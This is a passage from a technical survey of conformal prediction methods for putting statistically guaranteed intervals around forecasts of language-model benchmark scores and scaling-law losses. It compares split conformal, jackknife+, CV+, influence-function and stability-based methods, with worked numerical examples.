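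Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*) consider the usual guarantee too weak for small calibration sets, which they encounter in engineering when they calibrate separately for each region of an aircraft. They replace that guarantee with one about the coverage that a single calibration set delivers. The lower tail of the beta distribution determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage by chance, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out.

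A developer can control that tail by choosing a larger error as q. If q is the largest of n errors, coverage is below 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls under 10% at n = 22. So with 22 calibration models, the developer can be 90% confident of at least 90% coverage by using the largest error instead of the second largest, which the ordinary rule would use. With 21 or fewer, no finite interval gives this guarantee. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) provides an algorithm for this calculation that either returns the stricter level or reports that the request is infeasible. For 90% confidence of at least 80% coverage, 11 models are enough.

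Full conformal prediction has no such general guarantee for a single data set. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a nonconformity score for which, with probability close to α, the past data give an interval that misses every future case. Average coverage is still 1 − α, because the intervals from the other data sets cover nearly every case. The score is contrived, and ordinary forecasters may well behave better. For split conformal prediction with independent cases, however, the beta distribution rules out this failure for every score.

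### Error measures for scores between 0 and 100%

The guarantee holds for any nonconformity score that the developer fixes without using the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the score the most important choice in applying the method, since it determines how wide the intervals are and which models' results fall outside them. Using the absolute error as the score gives every target model an interval of the same width, although benchmark scores near 0% or 100% have less room to vary.

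One alternative is to measure errors on the logit scale. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0 and to infinity as p approaches 1. The error is |logit(Y) − logit(f(X))|. Suppose the calibration errors give q = 0.5 and the forecast is 80%. The logit of 0.8 is 1.386, so the interval on the logit scale runs from 0.886 to 1.886. Converting back with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) gives about 71% to 87%. The interval extends 9 points below the forecast and 7 above it, and it can never pass 100%.

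The logit is infinite at scores of 0% and 100%, so a single calibration model with a perfect score would have an infinite error. The developer can avoid this by adding half a right and half a wrong answer to every model's results before taking the logit. This preserves the guarantee because the rule is fixed and the same for all models. But one question still changes the logit too much near the top. On a 198-question benchmark, going from 197 to 198 right answers moves the adjusted logit by 1.1, while going from 99 to 100 moves it by 0.02. A few nearly perfect models in a small calibration set can therefore widen the intervals for all the others.

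A normalized error divides the absolute error by σ(X), an estimate of how large errors usually are for models of that kind. The interval is then f(X) ± qσ(X). Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed this in 2002. The developer usually estimates σ from the fitting set, which is hard with only a dozen models. For benchmark scores, the developer can instead use a formula such as σ = √(f(1 − f)), where f is the forecast as a fraction. This σ is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, as the sampling error of a test does.

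The table compares the intervals that the three measures produce when their values of q give similar widths at a forecast of 80%.

| Forecast | Absolute error, q = 8 points | Normalized error, q = 0.2 | Logit error, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42–58% | 40–60% | 38–62% |
| 80% | 72–88% | 72–88% | 71–87% |
| 95% | 87–100% | 91–99% | 92–97% |

None of the three is right for all benchmarks. If most of the error comes from the choice of questions, the normalized error fits well, because it follows the same formula as that error. If the forecaster misjudges a model's ability, the logit is a natural choice, since many forecasters describe scores as an S-shaped function of ability. The measures hardly differ in the middle of the scale, so a developer whose models all score between 30% and 70% loses little by using the absolute error.

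Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, starts from a forecaster that already gives a range. Let L(X) and U(X) be the lower and upper ends. The error is

S = max{L(X) − Y, Y − U(X)}

which is the distance by which the score misses the range, or a negative number if the score lies inside it. The final interval runs from L(X) − q to U(X) + q. If the original ranges were too narrow, q is positive and widens them. If they were too wide, q is negative and shrinks them. Training a forecaster to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles takes far more data than 20 or 30 models provide. But some forecasters produce a range without that training, among them the four-skill method of Cai and colleagues, with its simulated 95% intervals, and language models, which will state a range when asked.

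### Language models as forecasters

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* tests how well language models forecast benchmark scores from written descriptions, using 2,290 pairs of descriptions and scores from 1,519 papers. Each description covers the task, data and testing method, but omits the dataset's name and all results. The scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The best forecaster in the study, GPT-5, had a mean absolute error of 14.7 points on 767 pairs from 2023–2024 and 14.8 points on 1,523 pairs from 2025. Always guessing the test set's average score gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. Classical regression methods using numerical encodings of the descriptions did only slightly better than guessing the average, with errors between 19.9 and 21.4 points. Seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts from the same descriptions, with an average error of 19.6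 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average on their questions.

GPT-5's accuracy on the 2023–2024 results may be partly due to memory, since its training data may have included the papers. But its error was similar in 2025, after its training data ended, which suggests that memory was not the main reason. A smaller test on 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed supports this. GPT-5 was off by 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search.

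To put a split conformal interval around such forecasts, the developer needs no fitting set, because the language model is already trained. Every past case can go into calibration:

1. Fix the language model, its version, the prompt and any search tool.
2. Collect past benchmark results that the model cannot have seen, and write a description of each.
3. Ask for a forecast of each score and compute the errors.
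4. Take the k-th smallest error and add it on both sides of later forecasts.

The second step protects the guarantee. If the language model has memorized some of the calibration scores, its errors will be smaller on them than on new benchmarks, and q will be too small. Search tools create the same problem. In the study, an audit found that about 70% of the source papers became identifiable when GPT-5 used its built-in web search on the older pairs, so the researchers switched to a search tool that excluded those papers.

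Results from the same paper also tend to be similar, and the 1,523 pairs from 2025 come from 579 papers reporting results. A developer who plans to forecast a benchmark from a new paper could draw one result at random from each of the 579 papers and take the 522nd smallest error. The interval would apply to a random result from another such paper, but not to a new target model, because the past cases include only GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

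The interval would be wide. The study reports mean errors, not the 90th percentile that a developer would need. If the errors are bell-shaped, the 90th percentile is about twice the mean, or roughly 30 points, so a forecast of 60% would become an interval from 30% to 90%. This is enough to recognise a benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard, but not to tell two competing models apart.

Some forecasts should have narrower intervals than others. In the test on new papers, GPT-5 with search gave a confidence above 50% for 23 of the 79 forecasts. Their mean error was 9.3 points, which implies a mean of about 16 points for the other 56. Both groups are large enough for separate 90% intervals, using the 22nd smallest of 23 errors and the 52nd smallest of 56. With only 23 confident forecasts, however, the second-largest error would set the width of their interval.

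*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the simpler alternative of asking a language model directly for a 90% interval. The 11 models tested answered 1,000 numerical questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, and could search a fixed collection of older news articles. None reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage at 61.5%. The sampling error with 1,000 questions is only about 1.3 percentage points, too small to explain the shortfall.

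The questions were about quantities such as the annual silver deficit, not benchmark scores. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value lay between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. Benchmark scores in per cent never get that large, so stated intervals for them may contain the true value more often. Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same developer. Using more computation to answer, by raising the reasoning effort setting from low to high, increased coverage from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 but changed it little for GPT-5.1.

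The stated intervals are still useful because all the models gave wider intervals, on average, where their estimates were further off. Conformalized quantile regression keeps these differences in width and corrects the coverage. If a language model states 62% to 74% for a benchmark and q is 9 points, the corrected interval is 53% to 83%. With the same q, a stated interval of 40% to 70% for another benchmark becomes 31% to 79%.

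*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) applied this correction to estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. It used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. Before the correction, the models' stated 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. The stated level hardly affected coverage. GPT-4o-mini, for example, covered 63% of the answers when asked for 90% intervals and 64% when asked for 99%. After the correction, coverage was close to the target for every model. The correction widened the intervals but reduced misses enough to lower a combined score, the interval's width plus a penalty for misses, by 25% at the 90% target and 59% at the 99% target.

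Results were less exact in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which puts conformal intervals around the grades that language models give to summaries. At a 90% target, coverage on two sets of summaries was between 83% and 88%. Adjusting the interval ends raised it above 90%, which the paper attributes to the unadjusted ends being sensitive to chance in the calibration step. Developers of benchmark forecasts can easily round both ends outward to the nearest possible score, which never reduces coverage.

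A calibration set is valid only for the forecaster whose errors it contains. When a provider updates a language model used as the forecaster, the developer must collect the new version's forecasts for all the calibration cases. This takes far less computation than fine-tuning, but the new version's training data may include those cases.

### Choosing the forecaster on the calibration set

So far the developer has fixed the forecaster before looking at the calibration errors. The guarantee breaks if the developer instead tries several curves, error measures or prompts and keeps the one that gives the shortest intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues show why with a simple case, in which a developer picks whichever of two finished forecasters has the lower error on the calibration set, then takes q from those same errors. The chosen forecaster's calibration errors are small partly by chance,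 and that chance doesn't carry over to the target model, which had no influence on the choice.

The effect can be large when there are few calibration models. Suppose a developer compares several equally good forecasters with unrelated errors and keeps the one with the smallest q. With nine calibration models and a nominal coverage of 90%, choosing between two forecasters reduces average coverage to 85%, and choosing among five reduces it to 78%. Real forecasters tend to fail on the same models, so the loss should be smaller.

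Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, call this loss tuning bias. They define it as the coverage gap when tuning and calibration use the same cases, minus the gap when tuning uses separate cases. For a choice among M candidates with n independent calibration cases, they prove that

tuning bias ≤ √(ln(2M)/(2n)) + 1/(√(2n) · √(ln(2M)))

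With ten candidates and 1,000 cases, the bound is 5 points. With ten candidates and 19 cases, it is 37 points, which is too large to be useful. The paper acknowledges that the bound is loose. With five candidates and nine cases, it is 51 points, while the loss in the example above was 12 points.

They also measured the bias on image classifiers, where tuning meant adjusting the classifier's probabilities. The bias grew with the number of adjustable constants and shrank with more calibration cases. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used 5,000 calibration images. The bias was 0.04 points for a method with one constant and 6.63 points for a method with two constants per class. Retuning the network's last layer gave a bias of 21.3 points, but only 0.02 points when they required the tuning to preserve the order of the classes.

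Zeng and colleagues conclude that simple tuning on the calibration set does negligible harm, but their calibration sets had at least 1,000 images. The conclusion does not carry over to a developer with 19 models, for whom even choosing between two curves can lower coverage by several points. It may apply to language models that forecast from descriptions, where hundreds of calibration cases are available and the choice is often between a handful of prompts.

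A developer who repeats the random division of the past models and keeps the division with the shortest intervals is selecting on luck. Removing a calibration model because its error looks like an accident is also selecting on luck, unless the developer fixed the removal rule beforehand and that rule would also have excluded the target model.

With few models, it is safest to choose the curve and the error measure from earlier publications or from the fitting set. If there are 30 past models, the developer can compare candidate curves by cross-validation on 21 of them, repeatedly fitting each curve to most of the 21 and testing it on the rest. The developer then fits the best curve to all 21 and computes q from its errors on the other nine. The comparison may still pick the wrong curve because it uses only 21 models, but this widens the interval without reducing its guaranteed coverage.

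## Methods that need a handful of refits

Setting aside nine of 30 past models for calibration leaves only 21 for the fit, and the interval depends on which nine are randomly chosen. Full conformal prediction avoids both problems but requires a refit for every trial score of every target model. Several methods need far fewer refits, usually one for each past model or group of past models, and reuse them for every later target.

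### Leaving out one model at a time

The jackknife, which dates from the 1950s, fits the forecaster n times, each time without one of the n past models, and measures the error on the model left out. It then fits the forecaster to all n models and forms an interval that extends from the new forecast by the k-th smallest error on each side, where k is again (1 − α)(n+1) rounded up. Each error comes from a model left out of the fit, as with a calibration set.

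The jackknife nevertheless has no general coverage guarantee. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that the forecast for the target model comes from a fit to n models, while the errors come from fits to n − 1, so the forecast and the errors are not quite comparable. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which the forecaster is always less accurate with n cases than with n − 1, and the jackknife interval never contains the true value.

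Their alternative, the jackknife+, also uses the reduced fits to forecast the target model:

1. For each past model i, fit the forecaster to the other n − 1 models. Call the result f₋ᵢ.
2. Compute the error on the model left out, Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|.
3. Forecast the target model with f₋ᵢ, and write down f₋ᵢ(X) − Rᵢ and f₋ᵢ(X) + Rᵢ.
4. For the lower end of the interval, sort the n values f₋ᵢ(X) − Rᵢ and take the one in position α(n+1), rounded down. For the upper end, sort the values f₋ᵢ(X) + Rᵢ and take the k-th smallest.

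The nine models from the full conformal example illustrate the difference, with the average score as the forecaster. For 90% coverage, the interval runs from the smallest lower value to the largest upper value.

| Score left out | Average of the other eight | Error | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56.25 | 36.25 | 20 | 92.5 |
| 40 | 53.75 | 13.75 | 40 | 67.5 |
| 50 (two models) | 52.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 55 |
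| 60 (four models) | 51.25 | 8.75 | 42.5 | 60 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 70 |

The jackknife+ interval is 20 to 92.5, the same as the full conformal set found earlier. The two are always the same when the forecaster is a plain average, but they can differ for other forecasters. The plain jackknife gives 52.2 ± 36.25, or 16 to 88.5, which excludes a score of 90%.

### Why the guarantee is 1 − 2α

Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ interval contains the true score with probability at least 1 − 2α, or 80% for a nominal 90% interval. They assume that the cases are exchangeable and that the order of the past models does not affect the fit.

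The proof treats the n+1 models, including the target, as players in a tournament. For each pair, fit the forecaster to the other n − 1 models and see which of the two has the larger error. If the target's score lies outside the interval, the target had the larger error in at least (1 − α)(n+1) of its n comparisons, which leaves at most α(n+1) − 1 exceptions. Suppose s models have such a record. Any two of them also met each other, and at least one of the two did not have the larger error, so each of these s(s − 1)/2 meetings uses up an exception. That gives

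s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s(α(n+1) − 1), and so s ≤ 2α(n+1) − 1

Because the models are exchangeable, the target is no more likely than any other model to be one of the s, so the probability of a miss is at most s/(n+1), which is less than 2α.

For small collections, this count gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem. With nine models, s is at most 1, so the guarantee is the full 90%. With 30 models, the interval ends at the third most extreme value on each side. A model outside it has at most two exceptions, so s is at most 5 and coverage is at least 26/31, or 84%. Ending the interval at the second most extreme values instead makes it somewhat wider, but lowers the bound on s to 3 and raises the guarantee to 28/31, just over 90%, without any extra fits.

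Barber and colleagues also propose a more cautious version, the jackknife-minmax. It takes the range from the lowest to the highest of the n forecasts for the target and extends each end by the k-th smallest error. This restores the 1 − α guarantee at every sample size, but the intervals are usually wider than necessary. In the nine-model example, the interval is 13.75 to 92.5.

### Coverage in practice

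The factor of two rarely matters in practice. Barber and colleagues simulated 100 past cases and fitted least-squares regressions with 5 to 200 features, aiming for 90% coverage. With few features, the jackknife and jackknife+ gave nearly identical intervals with about the right coverage. At 100 features, where removing one case can change the whole fit, the jackknife's coverage fell to about 50%, while the jackknife+ stayed near 90% with only slightly wider intervals. The jackknife+ widens its intervals when the reduced fits give different predictions for the target.

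They then drew 200 training cases from each of three real data sets, on crime rates, blog comments and medical visits, and tried ridge regression, random forests and neural networks. Over 20 repetitions, the jackknife+ had coverage very close to 90%. Split conformal prediction, which fitted each model to half the cases, gave intervals that were sometimes about as wide as the jackknife+ intervals and sometimes much wider. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) also describes coverage near 1 − α as typical of the jackknife+.

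The theoretical explanation is stability, meaning that removing one case seldom changes the forecast much. If the change exceeds ε with probability at most ν, then a jackknife+ interval widened by 2ε at each end has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar result for a slightly widened plain jackknife. These bounds are of little use with 30 models, because keeping the loss of coverage under 5 percentage points would require ν below 0.00016. The evidence for near-90% coverage in small collections is therefore mostly experimental, and the experiments used 100 or 200 cases.

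The extra fits are practical for a scaling curve. On Bryant and Liu's smallest collection, the jackknife+ needs 35 fits of each curve, compared with the 200 in their bootstrap. If a developer forecasts with the average of such resampled curves, the leave-one-out fits may need no extra work. Barber and colleagues note that a random forest without case i is the average of the trees whose resample omitted that case, and the same holds for curves. With 35 runs, about 36% of the resamples omit any given run, which leaves roughly 72 of the 200 curves to average.

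### Leaving out groups

The CV+ method divides the past models into K equal groups and leaves out one group at a time. Each model's error comes from the fit that excluded its group, and the interval is computed from these errors and fits using steps 3 and 4 of the jackknife+. This takes K fits instead of n, but each fit uses fewer models, so the errors tend to be somewhat larger and the intervals somewhat wider.

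The guarantee is also weaker:

coverage ≥ 1 − 2α − min{ 2(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1), (1 − K/n)/(K + 1) }

With 30 models split into ten groups, a nominal 90% interval has guaranteed coverage of 74%, and with five groups, 66%. Actual coverage is usually close to 90% or above it, but leaving out groups instead of single models makes little sense when fitting a curve 30 times takes almost no time.

CV+ makes more sense for slower forecasters and larger collections of models. With the four-skill forecaster and the 285 models of Cai and colleagues, the jackknife+ would need 28.5 million optimisation steps, while CV+ with five groups would need 500,000. In this case CV+ guarantees 77% coverage, close to the 80% of the jackknife+.

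Cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk proposed before CV+, uses the same K fits but tests each candidate score y separately. For every past model i, it compares Rᵢ with the distance between y and the forecast from the fit that left out i's group. It keeps y if Rᵢ is at least as large as this distance for enough of the past models. The resulting set of scores always lies inside the CV+ interval and can have gaps. Barber and colleagues show that their coverage bounds also apply to this method, including the 1 − 2α bound when each group is a single model.

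### Approximating the refit with influence functions

Even five or ten fits are too many if each one means training a large network. Influence functions need only one fit. They estimate how the fitted constants would change if the developer added or removed one case. The estimate depends on how much the error on that case changes when each constant changes slightly, and on how sharply the total error rises as the constants move away from their fitted values.

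*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (Abad, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) applied this to classification, where the candidate answers are a short list of labels. With 1,000 training cases and 100 test cases, full conformal prediction took about five days because it refitted the model for every candidate label and every case left out. The approximation took less than an hour. Its errors shrink as the training set grows, and from about 500 cases the two methods had the same error rate. But Abad and colleagues could not prove coverage for a finite sample.

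Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, extended the idea to numerical forecasts. For a trial score y, they approximate the refitted constants as

θ(y) ≈ θ + (y − f(X))/(1 + h) · H⁻¹φ

Here θ is the set of constants from the single fit, φ is the rate at which the target's forecast changes with each constant, H is the curvature of the fitting problem, and h is φᵀH⁻¹φ, which measures how much the target can influence the fit. The method also replaces the network with its straight-line approximation around θ. Each error is then the absolute value of a linear function of y, so the developer can solve for the ends of the interval as in least-squares regression, without testing a grid of y values.

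The intervals were often narrower than split conformal ones, though part of the gain came from lower coverage. On 308 measurements of yacht hulls, they had an average width of 1.59 and coverage of 87.4%, compared with 2.55 and 89.6% for the split method. The target was 90%. On 45,730 protein structures, the intervals were about a fifth narrower, but coverage was only 87.5%. The method has no coverage guarantee because the refit is approximate.

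They do offer a version with a guarantee, which trains the network on one part of the data and then applies exact full conformal prediction to the network's linear approximation on the other part. On the protein data, coverage rose to 89.8%, but the intervals were only 3% narrower than split conformal ones. *Approximate full conformal prediction in an RKHS* (2026) derives coverage bounds for its influence-function intervals. These bounds apply to kernel methods, a family of smooth regression techniques, but not to neural networks in general.

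Influence functions have limited use in benchmark forecasting, because curves are quick to refit and neural forecasters usually have enough past runs for a calibration set. The exact calculation also requires inverting a matrix with one row per parameter, which is feasible for Tailor and colleagues' networks with 50 units per layer but not for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. For larger networks, they restrict the calculation to the last layer or use other approximations.

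### Bounding the effect of a refit

A bound on how much a refit can change the errors is enough to keep the full coverage guarantee. *Stable Conformal Prediction Sets* (Ndiaye, 2021) fits the forecaster once, with an arbitrary trial score for the target, and widens the interval by the largest change that any other trial score could cause. The widened interval contains the full conformal set, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. The method needs a new fit for each target model. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Zhang, 2025) instead bounds the effect of adding the target to the training data, so one fit to the past models works for every target.

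In the nine-model example, the average score is 52.2 and the largest error is 32.2. A tenth score between 0 and 100 can move the average by at most 5.2 points. The developer adds this amount to the largest error twice, once for the past model's error and once for the target's, which gives 52.2 ± 42.7, or about 10 to 95. The exact set was 20 to 92.5, so avoiding the refits makes the interval about 13 points wider.

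More data reduces this penalty. For regressions that penalize large coefficients, Lee and Zhang's bound is proportional to 1/(n+1) and inversely proportional to the strength of the regularization. In their simulation with 100 past cases and 100 targets, the intervals were about as short as those of full conformal prediction and took about as long to compute as split conformal intervals.

The difficulty is finding a valid bound for a given forecaster. The formulas for penalised regression require a convex fitting problem, which rules out the Chinchilla law when its exponents are free. There is also a proven bound for neural networks, but it can grow so large that the interval is useless. The experiments with a small network therefore used the bound for convex problems. Coverage remained adequate, but the theorem no longer guaranteed it.

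### Refitting by changing the input

Some networks, like MatrixFormer, use in-context learning, which means they predict from past cases in their input without changing their weights. They therefore need only another run instead of a refit.

In *From predictions to confidence intervals*, Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this with transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained a simplified transformer on artificial linear regression tasks, each with its own random coefficients and noise. For a new task, they gave it n past cases and the target with a trial score, and it returned a prediction for each of the n+1 cases. They computed the errors from these predictions and kept or rejected each trial score by the usual rule.

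Over 1,000 test runs with 15, 30 or 50 features, coverage approached the 90% target as the number of past cases grew. It closely followed the coverage of full conformal prediction with ridge regression, while the split method varied more when there were few cases.

The time saved was modest. With 50 past cases, the transformer took 0.31 seconds and ridge regression 0.41, a saving of about 24%. With 300, the times were 0.38 and 0.42 seconds, a saving of about 10%. An earlier workshop paper on the method, *An empirical study of in-context uncertainty quantification with conformal prediction*, calls the reduction significant, but the transformer first needs 10,000 training steps. Ridge regression is also a weak baseline for speed, since an exact formula can replace its grid of refits. The saving could be much larger for forecasters that take hours to refit, but the study did not test any.

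Huang and colleagues also changed the range of the inputs and the size of the coefficients after training the transformer. Coverage stayed near 90%, although the results moved further from those of ridge regression. The theory predicts this because the past cases and the target still shared a distribution. The experiment shows that the transformer's training data need not match the task. It does not show that the intervals would keep their coverage if the target model differed from past models.

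The guarantee requires that the order of the cases not matter. Huang and colleagues met this requirement by letting every position in the input draw on every other. In an ordinary language model, each position draws only on earlier ones, so a target at the end of the prompt has a different role from the cases before it. A developer can still use the jackknife+ with such a model by leaving one past case out of each prompt and shuffling the rest at random each time. No case then has a favoured position, and the 1 − 2α guarantee applies.

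Such a forecaster must still be accurate enough to be useful. *Conditional Conformal Prediction for In-Context Learning* (Lin, 2026) tested pretrained language models on regression problems written as text. With very few features, Nemotron-120B's predictions closely matched those of least squares. With 20 or more features, the tested models did little better than guessing the average on linear and quadratic problems. A scaling law with only model size and data as inputs is therefore a more promising task than one with dozens of training settings. For transformers trained on regression tasks, Lin's conformal intervals had 93.1% to 96.1% coverage at a 95% target, but they used 800 calibration cases.

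Networks for tables are a more natural fit. TabPFN makes predictions from a table of labelled cases without updating its weights, and *TS2TabPFN* (2026) describes its input as a set whose order does not matter. With 30 past models, the jackknife+ takes 30 runs of such a network and no training. TabPFN also produces its own prediction ranges, but Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, found that these can cover too little or too much. In one artificial example, a region had to hold about 96.8% of the predicted probability to reach 95% coverage. They corrected the coverage with a calibration set, and found that moving cases from the network's input to calibration could improve coverage while making the forecasts less accurate.

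### Choosing a method

Only some of these shortcuts keep the full guarantee. Stability bounds keep it if someone has proved the bound for the forecaster in use. In-context learning keeps it if the network's output doesn't depend on the order of the examples and the grid contains every possible score. The jackknife+ and CV+ don't need trial scores, but their guarantee is weaker. Ordinary influence functions are fast but lose the guarantee. For a curve fitted to 20 to 50 models, the jackknife+ is usually the best compromise. In the table, n is the number of past models and K is the number of groups.

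| Method | Fits of the forecaster | Data in each fit | Guaranteed coverage | Curve | Matrix method | Trained neural forecaster | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | fitting set only | 1 − α | if models are plentiful | if models are plentiful | best choice | best choice |
| Discretized conformal | one per grid value and target | all models and the target | 1 − α | yes | for a few targets | too slow | no, order matters |
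| Plain jackknife | n + 1 | all but one, then all | none | jackknife+ is safer | jackknife+ is safer | too slow | jackknife+ is safer |
| Jackknife+ | n | all but one | 1 − 2α | best choice | yes | too slow | with shuffled examples |
| Jackknife-minmax | n | all but one | 1 − α | yes, but wide | yes, but wide | too slow | shuffled, but wide |
| CV+ and cross-conformal | K | all but one group | 1 − 2α, minus a correction | if fits are slow | for large tables | if K fits are affordable | with shuffled examples |
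| Influence functions | 1 | all models | none | unnecessary | unnecessary | small networks | no |
| Stability bounds | 1 | all models | 1 − α, with a proved bound | not for the Chinchilla law | no ready-made bound | bound often too loose | no |
| In-context learning | none, but one run per trial score and target | all models and the target | 1 − α, if order has no effect and the grid is complete | does not apply | networks that fill in tables | networks that take cases as input | no, order matters |

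## Extrapolating from small training runs to a larger one

The guarantees so far assume that only chance decided which model is the new case. A developer who extends a scaling law from small training runs to a larger one deliberately violates this assumption. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

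Forecasting further beyond the largest past run adds error in two ways. First, the effect of a small mistake in the slope grows with distance. If the exponent of a term such as A/Nᵃ is off by 0.1, the forecast of that term drifts by a further 26% for each tenfold increase in model size. Second, the curve may bend at a scale that no past run has reached. An interval formula can allow for the mistake in the slope, but the past runs contain no evidence of a bend that starts at a larger scale.

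### Least-squares and bootstrap intervals

The simplest scaling law is a straight line between the logarithm of the loss and the logarithm of compute. If a developer fits it to n runs by least squares, the textbook prediction interval at log compute x is

forecast ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of the runs from the line, x̄ is their average log compute, and t is about 2 for 95% coverage. Without the 1 under the root, the formula gives the confidence interval for the line itself. The last term widens both intervals with distance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) plots such a band for artificial runs and notes that its width depends on a correct power law and a known floor (the constant E in the Chinchilla law).

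A prediction interval can miss the true loss when the fitted formula is wrong. Suppose the true loss is 2 + 2/2ˣ, where x counts tenfold increases in compute. The developer has ten runs at each of four compute levels, with losses of 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25 and almost no noise, and fits the straight line, which has no floor. At ten times the largest compute level, the line forecasts a loss of 1.78 with a 95% prediction interval from 1.61 to 1.97, which excludes the true loss of 2.125.

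The formula treats the curvature as random scatter around the line, and random scatter doesn't accumulate in one direction. A bootstrap of the same 40 runs gives an even narrower range, roughly 1.7 to 1.85. The developer could see the problem here by plotting the residuals, since the line passes below the runs at both ends and above them in the middle. With noisier runs and gentler curvature, this pattern is easy to miss.

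*M3* (2026), which presents a model of financial markets, fits a scaling law to 20 runs (five model sizes, each with four amounts of data). It then adds randomly drawn residuals to the fitted losses and refits the law, 2,000 times. The 90% interval for one exponent runs from 0.281 to 0.485. The paper describes its intervals as conditional on the assumed formula, and adds that they omit variation between repeated training runs because each setting had only one run.

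The bootstrap can also be carried out incorrectly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published confidence intervals for the Chinchilla law were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published figure and repeated the bootstrap. For the exponent that determines how fast the best model size grows with compute, the new interval was about 0.045 wide, while the original was 0.001 wide. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, a difference of 0.045 in the exponent changes the recommended model size by 36%, compared with less than 1% for a difference of 0.001.

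The narrow interval reappeared when each refit started from the original solution instead of from scratch. Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the narrow interval to an optimiser that stopped too early. The two explanations are compatible, because a refit that starts at the original solution and stops early will stay close to it.

A forecaster can also allow for several curve shapes at once. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on artificial scaling curves. Some fall smoothly, some change slope up to three times, and some rise for a while before falling again. Given the first part of a real curve, the network returns a probability distribution for the rest. This helps with ambiguous cases, such as a flat start, which may mean that the loss has reached its floor or that it is about to drop.

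The network's uncertainty still depends on the curves it was trained on. If the observed part of a training curve was falling, Lee and colleagues allowed no further break after it, because they considered such breaks too hard to predict and found that allowing them would make the forecasts excessively uncertain. This is reasonable for accuracy, but it excludes the kind of surprise that a developer of a much larger model has most reason to worry about.

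### Split conformal intervals on log errors

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, replace the formula with split conformal prediction, which they apply to any fitted scaling law. They measure the law's error on each calibration run as |ln L − ln f(C)|, where L is the actual loss and f(C) is the forecast loss at compute C, and set q to the conformal quantile of these errors. The interval runs from f(C)·e^(−q) to f(C)·e^q, so its width is a fixed percentage of the forecast.

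A test of conformal intervals used artificial data resembling Pythia, a public family of language models of various sizes. At compute scales beyond the calibration range, conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 89.7% of outcomes, while least-squares intervals with a 95% target covered only 61.3%. The conformal intervals were also wider.

Both figures are for "joint" coverage. If this means that the intervals at all the held-out scales must contain their losses at once, the comparison is harder to interpret. With three held-out scales and independent misses, perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would have a joint coverage of 86%, so this stricter requirement could explain some of the shortfall. Similarly, 90% intervals would have a joint coverage of 73%, so a result of 89.7% would be higher than the usual guarantee provides, and some feature of the simulation would have to explain it.

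Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also claim to prove valid 1 − α coverage for any previously fitted scaling law, without distributional assumptions. The rank argument works for any curve and any error distribution, but it requires the target's error to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. Splitting the runs into two sets does not ensure this when the target lies outside the range of both. As *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out, conformal intervals do not control how a forecaster behaves beyond the range of the calibration data.

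Suppose the developer splits the 40 runs from before, fitting the line to five runs at each level and calibrating on the other five. All 20 calibration errors are between 0.04 and 0.05, so the 90% interval at the next level is 1.69 to 1.87. It misses the true loss of 2.125 by more than the least-squares interval did. Another random split would give the same result.

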